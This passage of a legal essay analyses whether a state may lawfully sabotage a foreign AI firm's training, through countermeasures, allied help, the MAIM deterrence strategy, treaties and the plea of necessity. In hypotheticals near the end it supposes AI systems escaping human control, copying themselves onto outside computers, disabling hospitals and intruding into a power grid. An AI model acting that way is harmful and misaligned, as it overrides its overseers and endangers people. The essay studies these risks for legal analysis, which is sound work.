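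This principle is older than the Articles. In 1915 a German submarine sank the *Cysne*, a Portuguese ship carrying timber to Britain, while Portugal was neutral. Germany argued that it had treated such cargoes as contraband in reprisal for British breaches of the law of naval war. The United Nations' *Article 22. Countermeasures in respect of an internationally wrongful act*, which reprints the Commission's commentary, quotes the arbitrators' 1930 ruling that a state may take reprisals only against "the provoking State". They therefore held that British breaches couldn't excuse what Germany had done to Portugal. They accepted that a lawful reprisal may affect the nationals of an innocent state, but only indirectly and unintentionally.

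### Interests and rights

A countermeasure may harm a third state's interests, but it may not breach that state's rights. In the Commission's example, an injured state suspends the responsible state's transit rights, and a third state whose trade depends on the same route may lose business. The third state can't complain unless the injured state had promised it that the route would stay open.

Suppose 40 companies in State C pay to use Firm F's models, and State A's interruption delays the next version. The companies lose money and State C loses some tax revenue. State C has no legal claim, because State A never promised it that Firm F would release its models on time. But State A may have to consider the losses when it judges proportionality.

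The result would be different if State A and State C had a treaty promising not to disrupt digital services that each other's companies use. The same delay might then breach State C's rights, and State A couldn't use State B's actions as a defense.

### Firm F's computers in State C

State C has a stronger complaint if State A breaks into computers on State C's territory. CCDCOE's *Scenario 17* notes that sovereignty covers private computers too, so it doesn't matter if a company from State B owns or rents them. Whether State A violates State C's sovereignty depends on the same disputed tests that applied to State B's original attack. The table assumes that sovereignty is a binding rule, but on the British view, the first three proposals would wrong State C only if they were coercive or amounted to force.

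| Proposal | State A acts on computers in State C | State A acts only on computers in State B |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt training for ten days | Breach if any unauthorised entry is enough, doubtful if the harm must be significant | Probably no breach towards State C |
| Secretly corrupt the training data | Breach if any unauthorised entry is enough, otherwise depends on the harm | Probably no breach, unless the bad data does serious harm in State C |
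| Delete the weights and backups | Probably a breach, because the loss is large and permanent | Probably no breach, but any copies in State C survive |
| Damage the data centre | Use of force against State C | No force against State C, but still unlawful towards State B |

State A can probably interrupt the training without wronging State C. If Firm F's engineers run the computers in State C from an office in State B, State A could lock the engineers out of the control system in that office. The computers would sit idle but undamaged. Their owner might lose some rent, but that would harm State C's interests without violating its rights.

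Deletion is harder to confine to State B. To delete the weights "together with the backups", as the officials propose, State A would also have to delete any copies in State C. If it left a complete copy there, Firm F could restore its models, and the operation would be more like an interruption. That would do far less damage and be much easier to justify in relation to State B, but it would not achieve what the officials wanted.

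Firm F might also rent its computing from a cloud company. Suppose State A disables the company's login system in State C to keep Firm F out, and State C's tax office uses the same system. State A has then interfered with State C's tax collection, which is an inherently governmental function. State A can't justify this by saying it aimed only at Firm F, because it has breached a separate duty to State C.

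Cloud companies can also move work between countries, so the computers State A has entered may not be where it thought they were. State A would need to check their location immediately before acting and design its program to stop if the work had moved.

Some customers may hold copies of Firm F's models on their own computers. If a bank in State C has bought a copy, State A can't treat that copy as part of State B's AI programme. Deleting it would harm the bank on State C's territory, and neither the bank nor State C has any part in the dispute.

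### If State C agrees

A state's valid consent excuses what would otherwise be a breach towards it, within the limits of that consent (Article 20). State C's government has to give this consent, because the owner of a data centre can't waive the state's rights. If the government agrees only to a ten-day interruption, that doesn't allow State A to delete the weights.

If State C consents, State A might not need the law of countermeasures. State B's sovereignty protects its own territory, so if State A's engineers work only on computers in State C, they seem to breach no duty to State B unless a treaty protects Firm F's business there. Without such a treaty, the interruption would be an act of retorsion. State C could probably get the same result more simply by using its own law to order the data centre to disconnect Firm F.

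This would shift much of the legal risk to State C. Customary law and many investment treaties limit what a government may do to foreign property on its territory. If State C let State A delete Firm F's models, State B could complain that State C had allowed the destruction of a foreign company's property without compensation. State C couldn't easily defend this as a countermeasure, because State B's attack didn't injure State C. It would have to show that a state may take countermeasures on behalf of another state.

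### What allies can do

Allies can do a good deal without such a right. In the CCDCOE's scenario, which is also invented, a state suffers a ransomware campaign against its hospitals, trains and courts. It asks its allies to publicly blame the attacker, impose asset freezes and travel bans on the people responsible, and destroy the computers used in the attacks.

Publicly blaming the attacker is retorsion. The freezes and travel bans are normally lawful too, as long as they don't breach a treaty or someone's immunity. Destroying the computers would breach a duty to the attacker, so the allies would need an excuse of their own. (If it caused physical damage, it might also be force.)

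Delerue distinguishes two excuses that governments often confuse. He uses "third-party countermeasures" for responses to a breach of a duty owed to all states, such as the ban on genocide, or to a group that includes the responding state, whether or not the victim asks for help. He uses "collective countermeasures" for those an ally takes at the victim's request, even if the responsible state owed the duty only to the victim.

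### Duties owed to all states

Under Article 48, any state may demand an end to the breach of a duty owed to the international community as a whole. Whether it may also take countermeasures is disputed. The Commission provisionally accepted the idea in 2000, then dropped it after several influential governments objected. Article 54 now preserves only the right to take "lawful measures".

Some scholars argue that this includes countermeasures, because the law excuses them and so makes them lawful. But this argument is circular, because a countermeasure is excused only if the state was entitled to take it, which is the point in dispute. The Commission left the matter to "the further development of international law".

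Since then, governments that weren't directly injured have frozen assets or restricted trade and flights in response to abuses by Myanmar's junta, the Gaddafi government in Libya and the Assad government in Syria, and to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Scholars often interpret these measures as third-party countermeasures. However, some may have been retorsion, and a measure is weak evidence of a right to suspend a duty if the government doesn't say which duty it is suspending.

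Even if states have this right, it probably wouldn't help State A's allies. In *Barcelona Traction*, the International Court of Justice gave examples of duties owed to all states, including the bans on aggression and genocide and protection from slavery and racial discrimination. State B corrupted one training run, which breached the duty it owed to State A to respect State A's territory. Austria accepts third-party countermeasures but says that cyber activities would rarely breach a duty owed to all states.

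A duty isn't owed to all states just because breaking it has wide consequences, so it wouldn't be enough for officials to argue that advanced AI matters to the whole world. If State A's project was developing a malaria vaccine, people in many countries might die because of the lost month. Those countries would have an interest in getting the vaccine on time but no right to it, and the same is true of State C's companies when Firm F's models arrive late.

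Third states would have a legal interest in an operation that amounted to aggression, because the ban on aggression is owed to all states. States could also create a common duty by treaty. Suppose State A, State B and ten others agreed not to sabotage one another's AI projects because they all feared an accident. The other members would then have a legal interest in any breach. If State B sabotaged a project in State A, they could demand that State B compensate State A, but their right to take countermeasures would still be disputed unless the treaty settled it.

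### Countermeasures at the victim's request

If no common duty had been breached, an ally that sabotaged Firm F would have to rely on State A's request to justify it. The main obstacle to this argument is *Nicaragua*, where the International Court held that only the alleged victims, and not the United States, could take countermeasures.

The judgment may be narrower than it looks. Most of the argument was about armed force, and the Court had also found that the supposed victims hadn't properly asked the United States for help. James Crawford, who led the Commission's final work on the Articles, thought a request might have changed the result. In her Chatham House paper, Dias also finds it unclear what the Court meant about the peaceful measures the United States took. Still, the judgment as written goes against collective countermeasures, and no later judgment has approved them.

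Estonia reopened the question in May 2019, when President Kersti Kaljulaid told a NATO-affiliated conference that states that were not directly injured may take countermeasures to support the victim of a cyber operation. France rejected the idea four months later. By June 2025, Delerue found, 11 of the 33 states with published positions had said something about countermeasures by states that weren't injured:

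| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Permitted for breaches of duties owed to all, and at the victim's request | Costa Rica, Ireland |
| Permitted for breaches of duties owed to all | Austria, Colombia, Poland |
| Permitted collectively, without mention of duties owed to all | Estonia |
| Open to the idea, or in favour of some form | Denmark, New Zealand |
| Unclear | United Kingdom |
| Not permitted at the victim's request under present law | Canada, France |

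Six of the eleven states clearly accept some form of countermeasure by states that weren't injured, but fewer have shown support for countermeasures by an ally of State A. Austria, Colombia and Poland accept countermeasures by uninjured states only for breaches of duties owed to all, or haven't mentioned other breaches. That leaves Costa Rica, Estonia and perhaps Ireland, whose position refers especially to breaches of peremptory norms and doesn't clearly separate breaches of duties owed to all from other breaches.

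The other 22 states were silent, as were the African Union and the European Union in their common positions. Seven of the eleven states that spoke belong to the UN's Western group. Delerue concludes that no generally accepted view has emerged. Belgium, Slovenia and other states have published positions since, so his totals may be out of date. But a few more statements wouldn't create a customary rule without supporting state practice.

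### Should allies have this right?

The main argument for collective countermeasures is that the present rules favour strong states. For three weeks in April and May 2007, floods of internet traffic disrupted the websites of Estonia's government, banks and media. Estonia accused Russia. A country of 1.3 million people can do little by itself to make Russia comply, and the disruption probably wasn't serious enough to count as an armed attack, which would have let Estonia call on its allies to defend it.

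The UN Charter expressly provides for collective self-defence but not for collective countermeasures. Supporters of collective countermeasures think it makes no sense that a state that has been bombed may ask its allies to use force, while a state whose networks have been paralysed may not ask them even for peaceful countermeasures. This is a good argument for changing the law, but it doesn't show that the law already allows collective countermeasures.

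Schmitt and Watts (2021), in *Collective Cyber Countermeasures?*, argue that collective countermeasures are already lawful. They acknowledge that the law is unsettled but prefer Estonia's position, partly because the Commission identified no prohibition. Schmitt had taken the opposite view in 2014, and he says he changed his mind because of evolving threats and discussions with officials in many countries.

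Those reasons support creating a new rule more than they show that one exists. The lack of a specific prohibition doesn't help the ally's case much either, because breaking into Firm F's network would already breach the ally's own duty to State B if the intrusion violated State B's sovereignty. The ally would need a rule that excuses the breach, and the Commission chose not to provide one.

The argument about weak states is also less strong than it appears, because an injured state can respond without computers, for instance by freezing bank deposits, and its allies can use retorsion. If five large economies lawfully banned Firm F's products, that might put more pressure on State B than ten days of interrupted training would. But a small state may hold none of State B's assets, and trade agreements may prevent its allies from imposing a ban.

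The main objection is that more participants make mistakes and escalation more likely. Each ally would probably rely on State A's evidence, so if State A had blamed the wrong country, all of them would have committed wrongful acts against an innocent state. The combined harm could also exceed State A's own loss of $120 million. If State A and four allies each interrupted Firm F's training for ten days in turn, each interruption would cost the firm $40 million, for a total of $200 million. The allies would have to track the total harm and stop together once State B paid, but the Articles have no procedure for coordinating them.

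Strong states could also abuse the right. A government that wanted to hold back a foreign AI company could look for a small ally with a grievance against the company's home state and encourage it to ask for help. Crawford wrote that countermeasures, especially collective ones, are associated with "a history of power politics and gunboat diplomacy". In 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their land, sea and air links with Qatar, which they accused of supporting terrorism, and defended this as countermeasures. Some of them claimed to be injured themselves, but a broad right to act for others would make such campaigns easier to justify. Some governments also told the Commission that collective countermeasures could undermine the UN Security Council.

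A narrower right would meet some of these objections. It might require a written request from the victim, set a single limit on the total harm, and end all measures if the victim withdrew its request. No such rule exists, and governments rarely discuss these risks publicly. For now, an ally that sabotaged Firm F at State A's request would probably be acting unlawfully.

### Helping State A to act for itself

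An ally's safer option is to help State A carry out its own countermeasure. Dias says in her Chatham House paper that other states may do this as long as the help doesn't otherwise breach international law. Canada doesn't accept collective countermeasures, but it also says that an injured state may ask for technical or legal help if the injured state makes the decisions itself.

An ally could therefore train State A's engineers, analyse the evidence against State B or supply software for the interruption. It would have to be more careful about breaking into Firm F's network to find a way in for State A, because the intrusion might be a breach that the ally could not excuse as a countermeasure of its own.

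The ally's legal position also depends on whether State A's countermeasure is lawful. If it is, the ally is not helping with a wrongful act. But under Article 16, a state that knowingly helps another commit a wrongful act can be responsible for its help. The ally therefore risks being held responsible if it knows that State A never demanded payment from State B, or that State A plans to delete Firm F's weights.

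Lending people is harder to classify. Under Article 6, if a state places one of its organs at another state's disposal to exercise the second state's governmental authority, the organ's conduct counts as the second state's. An ally could in principle lend State A a team of military hackers on these terms. Their actions against Firm F would then be State A's, and State A could try to justify them as its own countermeasure. Delerue notes that governments have hardly discussed this possibility in their positions on cyberspace.

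For the arrangement to be real, State A would need to choose the target, give the orders and be able to stop the operation. If the hackers stayed at their own headquarters and kept taking orders from their own generals, their acts would still count as the ally's, whatever the two governments had written in their agreement.

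## Sabotage before an attack, and the plea of necessity

Suppose now that nobody has attacked State A yet, unlike in the earlier versions of the dispute. Firm F is about to train a much more powerful model, and State A's officials fear what State B might do with it, or what the model might do if Firm F lost control of it. The officials want to sabotage the training before it finishes.

State A can't justify this sabotage as a countermeasure, because State B has committed no breach. Building a powerful AI system violates no general rule of international law, even if it alarms a rival. In their Lieber Institute post, Corn and Jensen concluded that China's AI research in most cases isn't a prohibited intervention against the United States. State A can't rely on a breach it expects, either. As Arimatsu and Schmitt point out in *The Plea of Necessity* (2021), the law doesn't allow anticipatory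 countermeasures. If Corn and Jensen are right that some sabotage is lawful in itself, State A may not need an excuse. Otherwise, it needs one other than countermeasures.

Self-defence is a poor justification for sabotage before an attack. Many governments accept that a state may act against an imminent armed attack. The traditional test comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American ship that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Some governments now prefer a looser test, under which an attack is imminent once the victim is about to lose its last chance to prevent it.

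Even the looser test applies only if someone is going to attack. Firm F's model would give State B new abilities, which it might use for weapons, medical research or both. Corn and Jensen thought China's development of AI "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, fearing that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons, and called the bombing self-defence. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned it. State A's case would be weaker than Israel's, since an AI model has many more peaceful uses than a nuclear bomb.

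### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists expect governments to sabotage threatening AI projects anyway. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discusses a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A government whose rival was about to succeed would have a reason to disable the project, for fear that the rival might lose control of the system, or keep control and dominate everyone else. The paper argues that if every government expects such sabotage, none will dare to make an open bid for dominance. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

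The paper sets out a ladder of increasingly drastic actions. If State A took them against Firm F, it would need the following legal grounds:

| Step | Examples | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages | Usually none needed |
| Covert sabotage | Degrading a training run, making chips fail more often | An excuse, on most views of sovereignty |
| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, attacking a data centre by computer | An excuse, or self-defence if the effects amount to force |
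| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant | Self-defence or Security Council authorisation |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres | Self-defence or Security Council authorisation |

The ladder's steps don't match the legal categories exactly. Making chips fail counts as covert sabotage on the ladder, but it could be a use of force under international law if the chips burned out.

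Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities. They say they are describing how major powers may come to deter each other, much as Cold War analysts discussed mutual destruction without wanting a nuclear war. The distinction is fair, but they also recommend that states expand their arsenal of cyberattacks against AI projects. A government that took this advice would need to know when such attacks are lawful.

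Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) go further in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describing threats of sabotage as self-defence and saying that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". They present MAIM as pre-emption rather than retaliation, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. This may be good strategy, but they don't explain how developing a model would meet the test of an armed attack. They expect norms to shift in favour of sabotage as governments understand the danger. The law might change too, but State A can't justify sabotage now by predicting that it will.

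Deterrence also creates a legal problem that secret sabotage may avoid. To deter State B, State A must make its threat known. If it says "stop this project or we will wreck it", it presses State B to change a policy that State B is free to choose. That looks like coercion even in the narrow sense, so the threat could be a prohibited intervention on the British view as well. State A would then have committed the first breach, and State B could take countermeasures.

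### Permission by treaty

States could agree to allow some sabotage. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in training a model. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing.

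The draft provides for enforcing these limits through export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and through protective actions to disrupt the development of superintelligence "if needed". If States A and B both joined such a treaty, it could help State A in two ways.

First, it would impose a duty on State B, which State B would breach if it let Firm F train above the limit. State A could then consider ordinary countermeasures. State A would have a good claim to be an injured state, because each member would be holding back its own AI development on the understanding that the others were doing the same. The same reasoning applies to disarmament treaties.

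Second, a clause on protective actions could permit the sabotage directly. State B would have agreed to it in advance, so State A would breach no duty to State B if it stayed within the clause. State A would have to meet the treaty's conditions instead of the general ones for countermeasures, so the drafters would need to specify who decides that a violation has occurred, what warning State B must get, and whether the permission covers deleting weights or only stopping a run.

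A treaty can't give its members rights against a state that stays out, even if the coalition is strong enough to suppress dangerous development elsewhere, as Scher and colleagues hope it would be. If State B refused to join, State A would need another justification, such as authorisation from the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could veto it. A treaty also can't permit aggression, because the ban on it is peremptory. Scher and colleagues also accept that governments don't yet have the political will for the agreement they propose.

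### The plea of necessity

Without a treaty, State A's remaining option is to plead necessity. In March 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and its oil threatened the English coast. After other remedies failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil. Britain offered no legal justification, and nobody protested. The case still illustrates necessity, because Britain acted in response to the danger even though Liberia, where the ship was registered, hadn't wronged it.

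Necessity therefore requires no earlier breach. State A also doesn't have to prove who caused the danger, which is an advantage in cyberspace. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* notes that a state may rely on necessity against private hackers without attributing their conduct to a state, even if its response violates the rights of a state that isn't responsible. A victim state might also need the plea to excuse harm to third states that had done nothing wrong. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* gives the example of a victim that shuts down foreign infrastructure on which a whole region depends.

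A plea this broad is easy to abuse. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) cites Germany's invasion of Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, when the German chancellor told parliament that "necessity knows no law". Article 25 therefore bars a state from invoking necessity unless it meets several conditions. Rule 26 of the Tallinn Manual applies the plea to cyber operations.

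The state must be protecting an essential interest. There is no fixed list of these, but the Tallinn experts meant something of "fundamental and great importance" to the state. The Netherlands mentions the electricity grid, the water supply and banking. Germany includes protecting citizens from serious physical harm. A government can't make something an essential interest just by labelling it "critical infrastructure". State A's security would qualify, but its wish to stay ahead of Firm F would not.

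The interest must also face a grave and imminent peril. The International Court of Justice read this strictly in the Danube case, where Hungary argued that the dams endangered its environment and Budapest's drinking water. The Court accepted that necessity is part of customary law, but said the state invoking it is not the sole judge of whether the conditions are met. It required the peril to be objectively established, not merely possible, and found Hungary's fears too uncertain. A distant peril can still be imminent if it is "certain and inevitable". The International Law Commission added that some scientific uncertainty is acceptable if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

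The otherwise unlawful act must be the only way to protect the interest. If a lawful alternative exists, the state must use it, even if it costs more or depends on help from other states. The Court thought Hungary had alternatives, such as treating the river water before supplying it to Budapest. Arimatsu and Schmitt add that if several unlawful measures would be about equally effective, the state must choose the one that does the least harm to others.

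The act also must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state it affects, or of the international community. The Commission explained this to mean that the interest the acting state protects must outweigh the others. Arimatsu and Schmitt treat it as an absolute limit, so State A couldn't cripple State B's hospitals even to prevent a much greater disaster at home. The wording of Article 25 supports their reading, since it makes no exception for a greater disaster.

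Finally, a state can't invoke necessity if it contributed substantially to the danger. Hungary failed this condition too.

The Tallinn experts disagreed on whether necessity can justify the use of force. Some would have allowed it in limited cases, because a state might otherwise have no remedy against a devastating operation by unknown attackers. Others thought only self-defence or Security Council authorisation could justify force. The second view is safer, because the Commission did not intend Article 25 to govern the use of force.

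Most governments that have addressed necessity accept the plea. France said in 2019 that it might invoke necessity against a serious and imminent cyberattack that falls short of an armed attack, but CCDCOE also quotes its promise that such measures would remain peaceful. The Netherlands gave two examples of when the plea could apply: an almost complete loss of the internet and severe shocks to financial markets. Germany thinks that large-scale loss of function can be a grave peril even without physical injury, and that the peril can be less grave when the interest is more important. The Czech Republic endorsed necessity in 2024, according to the Cyber Policy Portal. ComplexDiscovery reports that NATO allies accept a narrow form of the plea.

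### An intrusion from Firm F's servers

Suppose someone is using Firm F's servers to break into State A's electricity grid. Two cities have lost power in midwinter, and the intruder is moving towards a third. State A can identify the servers but not the intruder, who might be a spy, a criminal or one of Firm F's own AI agents. State A wants to disable those servers for six hours while its engineers secure the grid.

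This is close to the best case for necessity. Power in winter is an essential interest, and the peril has already begun. The Commission wrote that the peril will not yet have occurred when a state pleads necessity, but Arimatsu and Schmitt sensibly reply that a state may also act to prevent further harm. Losing a few servers for six hours is unlikely to impair any essential interest of State B. State A's own security may have been poor, but the Commission excludes the plea only when the state contributed substantially to the peril.

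State A's main difficulty is showing that it has no other way to protect the grid. It might be able to disconnect the grid's controls from the internet, or ask Firm F to switch off the machines. If either would work, State A must do that instead of resorting to sabotage. Most of the Tallinn experts thought a state must also accept effective help from another government, while a minority looked only at the victim state's own abilities. State A's plea would be much stronger if State B and Firm F had failed to respond and the next blackout were minutes away. State A would also need good reason to think that the intruder couldn't move to other servers.

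If State A's plea succeeded, it could disable only the servers involved, and only while the danger lasted. It couldn't use the intrusion as an excuse to delete Firm F's weights. If the intruder were merely slowing down State A's AI project, the plea would probably fail, because such a delay is not in itself a grave peril to an essential interest.

### A predicted loss of control

Now suppose there is no intrusion, but Firm F plans to let its AI systems design their own successors with little human supervision. State A's scientists predict that this will produce a system that nobody can control and that might kill everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues think a developer that automated AI research at full speed would probably lose control.

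State A's best argument starts with the survival of its people. No interest is more essential, and on Germany's approach that lowers how grave a peril State A must show. State A could also argue that the danger is imminent even if the disaster is years away, because it can stop the training now but couldn't recapture a system that had escaped. The Tallinn experts accepted similar reasoning where a state has reliable intelligence that hackers will attack and is about to lose its last chance to prevent the attack.

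The strongest objection is that State A can't establish the peril. The Tallinn example assumes reliable evidence that an attack is coming, but here experts disagree about whether the disaster would happen. Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI could outperform people at every task. These figures are frightening, but they suggest that the disaster probably won't happen, so the peril is not "certain and inevitable".

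State A could answer that the risk itself is the peril. Pointing a revolver with one bullet in ten chambers at someone's head endangers them immediately, even though the gun probably won't fire. This is a serious argument, and a court might hesitate to demand certainty about extinction. But the revolver's odds can be checked by counting the bullets, while the 10 per cent figure is a judgement about systems that don't exist yet, and it concerns AI in general, not Firm F's next model. If governments could act on such estimates, any state with enough worried scientists could justify sabotaging its rivals.

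State A would also struggle with the other conditions. Sabotage might not be the only way to avert the danger, since State A could ask for inspections, propose a joint pause or go to the Security Council. Sabotage might also only delay the danger, because another company could build a similar system a few months later. A ten-day interruption might do State B little harm, but it would help only if State A could use those days to secure a lasting solution. Deleting every copy of Firm F's models would gain more time, but if State B's essential services depended on them, it could break the rule against seriously impairing another state's essential interests. And if State A's own AI programme was racing Firm F, State B could argue that State A had helped create the pressure to cut corners.

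Better evidence could change the result. If Firm F's model were already copying itself onto outside computers and starting to disable hospitals, and Firm F couldn't stop it, State A would be responding to an observed danger. The case would then resemble that of the intruder in the electricity grid.

### Compensation

State A may have to pay compensation even if its plea succeeds. Article 27 leaves open whether a state that relies on necessity must compensate for the "material loss" it causes. The Commission thought that without the possibility of compensation, a state could protect itself at the expense of an innocent one. Hungary accepted in the Danube case that necessity wouldn't remove its duty to compensate its partner.

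The Commission didn't specify when compensation is due and left the states involved to agree on it. State B would have a strong claim if it had done nothing wrong. If State A interrupted Firm F's training for ten days, it might owe the $40 million that its officials estimated earlier. If State A deleted the weights, it might owe $900 million and might never be able to prove that it had prevented anything.

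Offering to pay does not excuse a state that fails to meet a condition of necessity. If a court found that the peril was too uncertain or that State A had another way to protect itself, State A would be responsible for a wrongful act, just as it would be after a mistaken countermeasure.
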